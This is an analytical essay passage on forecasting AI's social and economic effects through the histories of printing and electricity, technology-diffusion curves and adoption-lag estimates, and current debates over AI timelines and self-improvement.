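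This is a strong argument against treating the printing press as the sole cause, and it agrees with Pettegree's account of how Luther built an audience. But it does not show that access stayed the same, since book prices fell and printing in German grew after 1517. The evidence supports a plainer statement than the slogan: printing made books cheaper, and more people gradually learned to read them.

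### Printing outside western Europe

If the press itself caused these changes, similar changes should have followed elsewhere. In the Ottoman Empire, the press was available early, but Muslims hardly used it. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenians and Greeks later had presses there. But the sultan did not authorise a press to print Turkish in Arabic script until 1727, and he excluded religious works. That press published its first book in 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg's press.

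The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin give a political explanation for Ottoman resistance to printing. Ottoman rulers relied on Muslim religious authorities to legitimize their rule, and the authorities' influence came largely from their control of religious learning. Mass printing threatened that control, so a sultan who allowed it risked losing valuable support. By 1450, European rulers depended less on the Church for legitimacy, so they had less reason to stop printers. The economists point out that the Ottomans quickly adopted gunpowder weapons, which strengthened the sultan without weakening the clergy. A general dislike of foreign inventions would not explain why they accepted gunpowder but resisted printing.

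Weak demand could also explain much of the delay, since few people could read and there were many scribes. The joined letters of Arabic script also required far more pieces of type than the Latin alphabet. The historian Kathryn Schwartz has questioned whether the bans that earlier writers attributed to sultans in 1485 and 1515 ever existed. After 1729, the new press published only about seventeen works in its first fourteen years, and printing in Turkish stayed rare until the nineteenth century. If rules had been the only obstacle, printing should have grown faster once the sultan relaxed them. But the relaxed rules still excluded religious works, which had been the largest market for printers in Europe.

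In the Ottoman Empire, existing institutions affected whether people printed at all, which reverses the usual account of printing changing institutions. We cannot tell from this case what would have happened to those institutions if printing in Arabic script had spread in 1500.

China is a better test of what printing does once it is common. People there were printing from carved wooden blocks by the eighth century. In the tenth, the government printed the Confucian classics, which candidates had to master for the civil service examinations. Under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, cheaper books helped far more men prepare for these examinations. Printing thus spread learning, as it did in Europe, but also tied educated people more closely to the state and its official texts. Buddhists printed as well, and by the sixteenth century China had a large commercial trade in novels and popular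 guides, but nothing like the Reformation followed.

Chinese printers generally used carved blocks instead of movable type, which complicates the comparison. Movable type was expensive to set up for a script with thousands of characters, and printers could store the blocks and print a few copies on demand. Someone who thinks the press was revolutionary could argue that only cheap movable type had such effects.

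Korean printers used metal type before Gutenberg. The oldest surviving book printed this way, a Buddhist text, dates from 1377, and the royal government set up a type foundry in 1403. The court controlled much of the printing and had little reason to publish attacks on its own authority. It produced small editions for officials and scholars, and most of these books were in classical Chinese, which ordinary Koreans could not read. German printers around 1520 worked for profit in a divided empire, and if one city banned a pamphlet, a printer in the next could sell it.

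## How the spread of a technology is measured

To compare how fast two technologies spread, economists usually start by counting adopters. Suppose $M$ farms or factories could use a technology and $m_t$ of them do in year $t$. The share $m_t/M$ is the extensive margin. For many technologies, this share rises slowly at first, then fast, and then levels off.

### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

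The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve, which economists borrowed from biology. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, write it as

$$Y_t=\frac{\delta_1}{1+e^{-(\delta_2+\delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the share of adopters in year $t$. The ceiling $\delta_1$ is the share at which adoption levels off, and the growth rate $\delta_3$ determines how steep the curve is. The constant $\delta_2$ shifts the curve earlier or later. The share rises fastest at half the ceiling, in the year $t=-\delta_2/\delta_3$, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

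The economist Zvi Griliches brought the curve into the study of technology with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted it to the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, separately for each state and for smaller districts. This summarized the data for each place in three numbers: an origin (when adoption began), a slope (how fast it went) and a ceiling (the share at which it leveled off). Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference in these numbers between places.

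*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a later article for scientists in other fields, reports that hybrid seed reached 10% of the acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Southern farmers adopted it later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies started where they could sell the most seed. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

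Once the seed was on sale, Iowa farmers also switched faster. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on land that was already productive. The ceiling was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt by 1959. It was only 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, because hybrid seed did not pay there except on the better or irrigated land.

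Griliches needed data on yields, farm sizes and seed markets to explain the curves, because he could not infer the causes from the curves alone. Comin and Mestieri list several processes that each produce an S-shaped curve. People may hear about a technology from earlier adopters, it may become profitable for some firms sooner than for others, or later adopters may copy whatever the first ones chose. Tankwa (2026) therefore treats S-curves as regularities in data, not as causes or laws, in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*.

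### Fitting the curve to factory motors

Electric motors in American factories make a convenient test. Suppose that they supplied 5% of the power for machinery in 1899 and 50% in 1919, and that the ceiling is 100%. Rearranging the formula with $\delta_1=1$ gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{Y_t}{1-Y_t}=\delta_2+\delta_3 t$$

In 1899 the left side is $\ln(0.05/0.95)=-\ln 19$, or about −2.94. In 1919 it is $\ln 1=0$. It rose by 2.94 in 20 years, so the growth rate is

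$$\delta_3=\frac{\ln 19}{20}\approx 0.147 \text{ a year}$$

When the share rises from 10% to 90%, its log-odds rise from $-\ln 9$ to $\ln 9$, which takes $2\ln 9/0.147$, or about 30 years. Half of that time comes after 1919, so motors should reach 90% around 1934.

The next table compares this curve with the shares that Devine assembled.

| Year | Logistic curve | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | under 5% |
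| 1909 | 19% | 25% |
| 1919 | 50% | 53% |
| 1929 | 81% | 78% |

Only 1909 and 1929 test the curve, since the other two years were used to fit it. It fits both fairly well, but the actual growth rate fell from at least 0.18 a year in the first decade to 0.12 in the second and 0.11 in the third. At the pace of the 1920s, motors would have reached 90% in about 1937. A curve fitted in 1909, using only the first decade, would have predicted 90% by about 1927, but the actual share in 1929 was still 78%.

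Even a perfect forecast of electricity's share of factory power would not have predicted the productivity surge of the 1920s, because most motors in 1919 were still in group drive, where one motor powers several machines.

### Forecasting from the start of a curve

The example assumes that the ceiling is known. Early in a technology's spread, nobody knows the ceiling, and the data contain almost no information about it. Suppose two technologies both start at 1% and grow at 0.15 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other 50%. After ten years the first has reached 4.3% and the second 4.2%. Small errors in the data would hide that difference, yet the first technology will end up with twice as many users.

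*Sigmoids behaving badly* finds that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the curve's midpoint to after it. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds that standard methods systematically underestimate the curve's ceiling, and can do so even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

Early forecasts look more promising when data on past technologies fill in what the early data lack. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They found that the S-curves had very similar shapes, although an asymmetric curve fitted better than the logistic one. When they hid the later data and forecast it from the earlier data, their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when they started from 5% of the final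 level and looked decades ahead.

The typical error is a factor of two, which is impressive, but some errors are much larger. For solar power in 2050, the 90% prediction interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range. The researchers also included only technologies whose data covered a complete S-curve, so their accuracy applies to technologies that complete one. A forecaster cannot yet know whether a technology with 5% adoption will do so.

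### How many people use it, and how much

A factory with one electric motor and a factory with a hundred both count as adopters. To tell them apart, economists also measure the intensive margin, which is how much adopters use a technology. Comin and Mestieri illustrate the two margins with credit cards:

$$\frac{\text{card payments}}{\text{population}}=\frac{\text{cardholders}}{\text{population}}\times\frac{\text{card payments}}{\text{cardholders}}$$

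The extensive margin is the share of people who have a technology, and the intensive margin is how much each of them uses it. If 40% of people have a payment card and each cardholder makes 50 payments a year, the average is 20 card payments per person. That average can double with no new cardholders if each existing one makes 100 payments a year.

How intensively adopters use a technology (the intensive margin) can matter more than how many adopt it (the extensive margin). Comin and Mestieri cite Gregory Clark's finding that, around 1910, most of the difference in productivity between countries' cotton mills came from how intensively they used their spindles and looms. Ristuccia and Solomou had a similar reason for measuring electricity per worker instead of the share of power from motors. Even the corn figures mix the two margins, since almost no Iowa farmers planted their whole crop with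 hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

The logistic curve works much less well when the measure includes how much each adopter uses a technology, known as the intensive margin. The share of adopters cannot pass 100%, but there is no obvious limit to how many payments a cardholder makes or how much electricity a factory uses. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. It concludes that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when the intensive margin is included.

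Comin and Mestieri report a later count by the same three economists, who fitted a separate curve to each technology in each country. They excluded obsolete technologies and cases where the data covered only the late stages of adoption. The logistic curve failed in 53% of the remaining 3,921 cases. In about half of the failures, the ceiling kept rising. In others, the fitted curve put a country's first use before the technology's invention, or the growth rate was negative. Cars per person fell in Tanzania, for example, because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

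How we measure a technology's spread can change a historical comparison. Printing spread through much of Europe within fifty years if we count the cities with a press, but the number of books printed was still growing three centuries later.

### Estimating the adoption lag

Later models drop the logistic curve and estimate the two margins separately. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, developed a way to estimate the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country. Comin and Mestieri extended the method to measure intensity as well. In simplified form, the curve is

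$$y_{ct}=a_c+bt+k\ln(t-v-D_c)$$

The left side, $y_{ct}$, is the logarithm of how much country $c$ uses the technology in year $t$. The year of invention is $v$, and $D_c$ is the country's adoption lag. Because of the logarithm on the right, use grows quickly just after adoption, then slows toward a steady long-run rate, $b$. The researchers assume that $b$ and $k$ are the same in every country, so every country's curve has the same shape. A longer lag moves the curve to the right. Less intensive use lowers $a_c$ and moves the curve down. The full version also adjusts for income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

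The method can estimate a lag even when the data start after a country's first use of the technology, because a curve bends most in its early years. The growth rate of use is

$$b+\frac{k}{t-v-D_c}$$

where the denominator is the number of years since adoption. Suppose that $k$ is 1 and that, after subtracting the long-run trend $b$, a country's use of electricity was growing by 5% a year in 1950. Then $1/(t-v-D_c)=0.05$, so the country had adopted electricity 20 years earlier, in 1930. Counting from 1882, its adoption lag was 48 years.

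Comin and Mestieri first estimated $b$ and $k$ from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and then applied those values to the other countries. This makes the strong assumption that the values are the same everywhere. When they let $k$ differ between countries, they could not reject a common value in 94% of cases, and the estimated lags stayed similar. But failing to reject a common value is weak evidence for it where a country's data are short or noisy.

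### Results for two centuries of technologies

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published the latest estimates in a working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* The paper adds mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars to the older data. The table compares it with Comin and Hobijn and with Comin and Mestieri (2017), *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*

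| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in poorer countries, relative to richer ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years | not estimated |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years | 47% |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 | 139 | 41 years | 53% |

The studies use similar methods and much of the same data, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. They also discarded many estimates as implausible or imprecise. Comin and Mestieri kept 65% of theirs, and Fink and colleagues kept 57%.

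Lags also vary widely around the 42-year average. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, the average lag for a single technology ranges from 6 years for the internet to 130 years for mechanical spindles. Across all technologies and countries, the middle 80% of lags run from 8 to 82 years. A forecaster who knows only that a technology is important therefore learns little from the overall average.

Countries waited an average of 47 years before they began using electricity. This lag is separate from the forty years that American factories took to gain much from electric power, which came after the United States had begun using it. A country could go through both delays in turn.

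Newer technologies have arrived faster. According to Comin and Hobijn, a technology invented ten years after another took about four years less to reach countries. A draft of their paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) notes that this acceleration continued throughout the two centuries studied, so it began long before computers.

Adoption lags fell faster in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the gap in how intensively countries used new technologies widened. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together account for about 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. This figure holds only if their model, in which technology raises productivity, is roughly right.

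Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed estimates, in which the only technologies from after 2000 are the 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Such short lags are also uncertain, because the researchers accept estimates that put adoption up to ten years *before* invention. Lags have clearly fallen, but neither the 15-year nor the 2-year figure is reliable enough for forecasting.

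They also find that poorer countries have caught up in how intensively they use the newest technologies. They estimate the intensity of 4G use in developing economies at 135% of the level in advanced ones. However, the data for 2G, 3G and 4G count the people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. These data are good evidence that companies and governments built networks in poorer countries, but not that people there use them more.

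WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, which draws on this research, says that the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. The contrast is real, but the report measures the telegraph's spread from its invention and ChatGPT's from the online release of a finished product, after decades of research on AI.

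WIPO says language models have spread quickly because they run on the existing internet, whereas a technology such as the electric car needs new infrastructure. Recent technologies that need their own equipment have often still spread slowly. Solar panels took more than half a century to reach 1% of the market, and a cleaner way of making iron took six decades. Regulation also affects how fast a technology spreads. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval. Genetically modified cotton then took about ten years to reach 80% of cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had simpler approval procedures.

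### What the figures leave out

The data begin with the mechanical spindle of 1779, so they cannot show whether printing spread quickly or slowly for its time. Comin and two other economists have compiled data that go back to 1000 BC, but these record only whether a region had a technology at three widely separated dates. Researchers can use them to compare regions, but not to measure how fast a technology spread between them.

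The researchers also chose technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues, for example, used ones that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. An invention that most countries ignored or soon gave up would not appear in the averages. So the averages can help a forecaster estimate how long a technology will take to reach other countries if it spreads, but not how likely it is to spread.

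The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. But Americans were driving electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century.

These studies measure the use of a technology, not how institutions respond to it. By their method, the United States adopted electricity with almost no lag, decades before most states regulated power companies. The Ottoman Empire would have a lag of only about forty years for printing, because the Hebrew presses in Istanbul would count as first use, even though printing in Turkish began more than two centuries later.

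## What each analogy predicts for AI, and the case that neither fits

Forecasters can test either comparison only if it rules out some outcomes. The table draws four predictions about AI from each comparison and lists a result that would count against each prediction. Dates run from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because most people who draw these comparisons have generative AI in mind.

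| Comparison | Prediction for AI | Historical basis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Firms use AI widely for years before productivity surges | Electric motors supplied half of American factory power by 1919, and the surge came in the 1920s | Productivity surges while few firms use AI, or soon after most begin |
| Electricity | New firms gain first | Only owners who built new factories could plan the whole site around motors | Old firms that add AI to existing routines gain just as much |
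| Electricity | Reorganisation takes decades | American factories took about forty years | Most large firms have rebuilt their main work around AI by the mid-2030s |
| Electricity | Effects are broad and fairly foreseeable | Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and engineers had described the gains by 1901 | Gains stay in a few industries, or come mostly from uses nobody expected |
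| Printing | Cheap content multiplies | Presses produced more books in fifty years than scribes did in a century | The output of text and images hardly grows |
| Printing | Conflict over authority comes early | The Reformation came long before scientific journals or copyright | Churches, courts, schools and professions absorb AI without serious disputes over whom to believe |
| Printing | General rules come long after the harm | Britain's copyright statute came 260 years after Gutenberg's press | Governments enforce general rules within a few years of the first serious harms |
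| Printing | Nobody names the largest effects in advance | Printers' early orders suggested that the press would strengthen the Church | Forecasts from the early 2020s already contain most of the largest effects |

Several of these results would not help us choose between the electricity and printing analogies. Slow productivity growth in the 2020s fits both, since economists have found no effect of printing on national productivity in the centuries after its invention. A surge before 2030 would count against both. A large increase in cheap text is weak support for the printing analogy, because anyone could have expected it from software that writes.

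The two comparisons differ most clearly on how well people can foresee AI's effects. This difference is hard to test because no one can list the effects that nobody has thought of. One test would be to collect forecasts written in 2023, ask historians in 2040 to name AI's largest effects, and count how many of those effects appear in the forecasts.

### The electricity case: a slow route from invention to use

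The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of the electricity comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still be a major one. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. This is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

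The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often run together. A review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates the three steps with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which have the same title as the paper, divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, making four stages. Each stage has its own limits on speed.

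| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable, and the last steps to a working product are hard |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
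| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model can pass the bar exam, for instance, but lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions, so a law firm can learn little from the result about whether a product will help. Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back invention, because AI developers have used up most of what models can learn from the internet and further progress requires models to learn from real use, a process that took decades for self-driving cars.

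The slides name the electrification of factories as the precedent for the last stage. They also give an early estimate that shows how a technology can be popular and still do little for productivity. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If people use AI for a share $h$ of their hours and get a fraction $s$ more done in those hours, then

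$$\text{rise in labour productivity} \approx h \times s$$

The slides put the rise at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that $s$ is about 25%. Under the formula, which doesn't include the number of users, people would have to use AI in 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10% at that rate. Fewer hours would be enough if each hour gained more, as happened when factories moved from group drive to a motor on every machine.

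In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they forecast gradual social effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing fast, and that they do not expect AI progress to stall. A disappointing or impressive new model should therefore not change anyone's mind about their forecast.

They also objected to treating deployment as diffusion. A company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers and connections to become cheap, and learned about the internet while they waited. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing this wait has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster because people constantly have to decide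 whether to use something new.

One of their observations gives a reason to doubt that AI will fully repeat electricity's history. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so those tasks rarely hold an organisation back. In law and science, competitors may use AI mainly to outdo one another. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many briefs, neither is better off and the court has more to read. Factories that rebuilt around electric motors produced more, but if much of AI's output cancels out, the economy might never see a comparable surge in production.

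The thesis is harder to test than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core "almost tautological" to readers who already share their view of how technology affects society, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They do predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. But both predictions concern what AI can do, so a forecaster could get them right and still be badly wrong about how fast firms reorganise.

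Their position on self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, has also shifted in emphasis. In the main text of the 2025 guide, they argue that the framework applies even if AI improves itself, because many limits lie outside the technology, but they concede in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this exception part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as the example. He also put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is one level above electricity in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's ranking. So he uses electricity as a guide to how fast AI will bring change, but expects the change to be larger than electricity's.

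### The printing case: effects that nobody could name

In a March 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can predict the longer-term results of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including those where AI destroys humanity. He also thought that society should go ahead with AI, much as earlier societies had with fire and the press.

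The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander pointed out that if astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching, people would be deeply uncertain about what it would do and would have good reason to worry.

Alexander is right that uncertainty about the details doesn't make disaster unlikely overall. If a hundred disasters each had a probability of 0.5% and no two could happen together, the chance of some disaster would be 50%. But he doesn't refute Cowen's historical claim, which matters more for forecasting social change. A forecaster who accepts both arguments would spread probability over a wide range of outcomes, including bad ones, and distrust any detailed story.

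But the historical claim is somewhat too strong. By the 1480s the archbishop of Mainz wanted to approve German translations before anyone printed them, so at least one official expected trouble over who could read and interpret religious texts, though he could not have foreseen Luther or the settlement of 1555. People near the start of a change may see which institution is under threat long before they can say how the conflict will end.

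Recent experience with AI gives Cowen some support. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer electricity as a model, but they think AI's social effects over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess". AI companions and the delusions that some chatbots seem to encourage surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened when the two wrote. They also mention a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but Kokotajlo has conceded that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is what we would expect from the printing comparison.

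Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher drew on the printing comparison in 2023 when they warned of a growing gap between human knowledge and human understanding, as people come to rely on answers whose reasoning they cannot follow. Luther's readers could compare his arguments with a Bible, and cheap printing gave them more ways to check what a priest told them, but someone who asks a model for an answer may have fewer ways to check it. If the three are right, the conflict over authority will be more about whether anyone can hold a widely trusted source to account than about the number of competing voices.

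Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans disagree in part, arguing in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to think of models as intelligent agents. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, a bureaucracy reduces people's lives to categories, and a large model summarizes a huge body of text and images. On this view, the useful predictions concern what happens when people get a new way to draw on what others have produced. For example, writers and artists will argue over who profits from the summaries, and culture may become more uniform or easier to explore. People will also have to build new rules and habits to keep the results reliable, as they did for print.

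This account usefully explains why the printing comparison might hold, instead of relying on a resemblance. But a library does not write software or run experiments, so the more people give AI whole jobs to carry out, the less of its effect the account can explain.

Ada Palmer starts the printing comparison with the computer. In the interview that Raven excerpts, Palmer defends that choice by pointing out that printing kept having new effects for decades, through pamphlets, news networks and eventually the newspaper. Palmer also complains that people who analyse Silicon Valley look at the past five years when they should look at the past twenty.

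The choice of starting date changes what a forecaster should expect now. If the count starts with ChatGPT, the end of 2026 corresponds to about 1454, when few people outside Mainz had seen a printed book. If it starts with the electronic computers of about 1945, as Palmer's does, the end of 2026 corresponds to 1531, fourteen years after Luther's theses. On that count, the conflict over authority should already be well under way, with social media as part of it, and generative AI should intensify it. This fits more easily with how quickly people began to argue about AI and truth.

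Palmer's view also makes the printing analogy's predictions harder to test on AI alone. If computing is a single revolution, a new dispute about false information could be an effect of generative AI or a late effect of the internet. Societies today also already have copyright, libel law and scientific journals, which took centuries to develop after printing arrived. Courts can start by applying existing rules to new cases, so a delay of 260 years is very unlikely whichever starting date is right.

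### A technology that could help with its own adoption

A shortage of people with the right knowledge slowed the adoption of both electricity and the printing press. A motor could not plan a factory, nor could a press teach anyone to cast type, but a sufficiently capable AI could supply such knowledge. A company can also copy a model far more quickly than a master can train an apprentice.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats this possibility as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. If so, the decades it took electricity to spread would be a poor guide, because firms had to solve every problem of electrification with human labour. This argument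 does not depend on how fast ChatGPT gained users.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) reduces the disagreement to whether AI can come to do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. To get there, theahura proposes paying people to let a company record them doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. This is a plausible route to many skills, but it is slow for rare tasks, and it leaves open whether a hospital or a court would let the resulting system do the work.

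The argument from self-improvement goes further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Together, these estimates imply that the number of AI workers of a given ability that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

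Suppose that AI and human researchers one day contribute equally, with one unit of effort each. A year later, at these rates, the total would be

$$1.04 + 25 \approx 26$$

units, or 13 times as much as before. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. The weakest step is the one from effort to progress. Thirteen times as many researchers would not make discoveries 13 times as fast if they had to share the same laboratories, or if the easier discoveries had already gone. The estimate also assumes that trends from the early 2020s continue until AI matches human researchers.

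The AI Futures Project thinks that point is close. Its well-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. (Alexander is the same Scott Alexander who replied to Cowen.) *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had at first advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

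In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) takes this to mean that AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even under the group's most aggressive model.

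They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AIs will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

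Much of this rests on METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues call their single biggest source of evidence. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Even if the guess of 80% is right, the same arithmetic means AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. The group also tried simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend on one model. But several of those methods use companies' own reports of how much AI helps them.

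Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds such evidence insufficient. He debated Kokotajlo on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. If it could, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil put the chance of this at 10 to 20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

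Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, the later of the two forecasts. That is still only 18 years after ChatGPT, less than half the time American factories took to gain much from electric power. Erdil's forecast may have changed, since he and a colleague argued in an April 2025 episode of Patel's podcast that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. The change could be smaller than fifteen years, because "full automation" and "artificial general intelligence" may not mean quite the same thing.

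### Limits that better software does not remove

Both forecasts are mainly about what AI will be able to do. But firms, courts and patients still have to use it, and people who favour the electricity comparison base their case on this. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have long been clear. Doctors who want to hand decisions to a chatbot face malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation.

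Narayanan uses radiology to show how wrong a forecast based on capability can be. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the tasks that make it up, and does not attribute the forecast's failure to any particular skill that radiologists have and AI lacks. The case is a reason to be cautious about predicting timing, but it does not show what would happen if an AI could do the whole job.

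Some people who expect fast progress accept part of this argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it naive to conclude from a current model that it could automate all office work, because models still learn too poorly on the job. Better AI could remove that limit because it lies within the technology, unlike the limits set by laws and buildings.

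The disagreement comes down to how much of the delay consists of work that AI could do. Suppose that reorganisation would take $T$ years without help, that AI can speed up a share $p$ of the work, and that it makes that share $k$ times faster. If the steps follow one another, the new delay is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left[(1-p)+\frac{p}{k}\right]$$

Suppose the delay would be forty years, as it was for electricity. If AI makes half of the work behind that delay ten times faster, the delay falls to 22 years, and if it makes the same half a hundred times faster, the delay is still about 20. But if AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the delay falls to less than eight years. A forecaster therefore learns more from estimating what share of the work AI can speed up than from arguing over how intelligent it will be.

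The history of factories gives only rough guidance on that share, because the obstacles to electrification eased at the same time. AI might have helped redesign machine tools and plan new layouts, but it would have done much less about old mills that were still too sound to scrap, or about the price of power before large turbines were common.

Physical limits may weaken sooner than legal ones. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will speed up most in mathematics and computer science, and much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

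New firms could avoid some organisational limits. In the 1920s a manufacturer who wanted a factory designed around electric motors needed land, a building and new machines. A company designed around AI may need only a few founders and rented computers, so it could compete with older firms without waiting for them to change. If so, the electricity analogy would be right that new firms gain first but wrong that the change takes decades. This is possible mostly in software, advertising and similar businesses, since a new hospital or bank needs a licence however few people it employs.

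So far, AI's early stages have not been exceptionally fast. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts about six years from breakthrough to first usable product for both computing and AI, compared with 14 for electricity, and about four more years until a product became a mass standard. It describes AI's spread at work as fast but not unprecedented. Its milestones are debatable, because it treats an 1896 power line from Niagara Falls as electricity's first usable product, although Edison had been selling power since 1882, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 as AI's, although few people had any practical use for it. The historian Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

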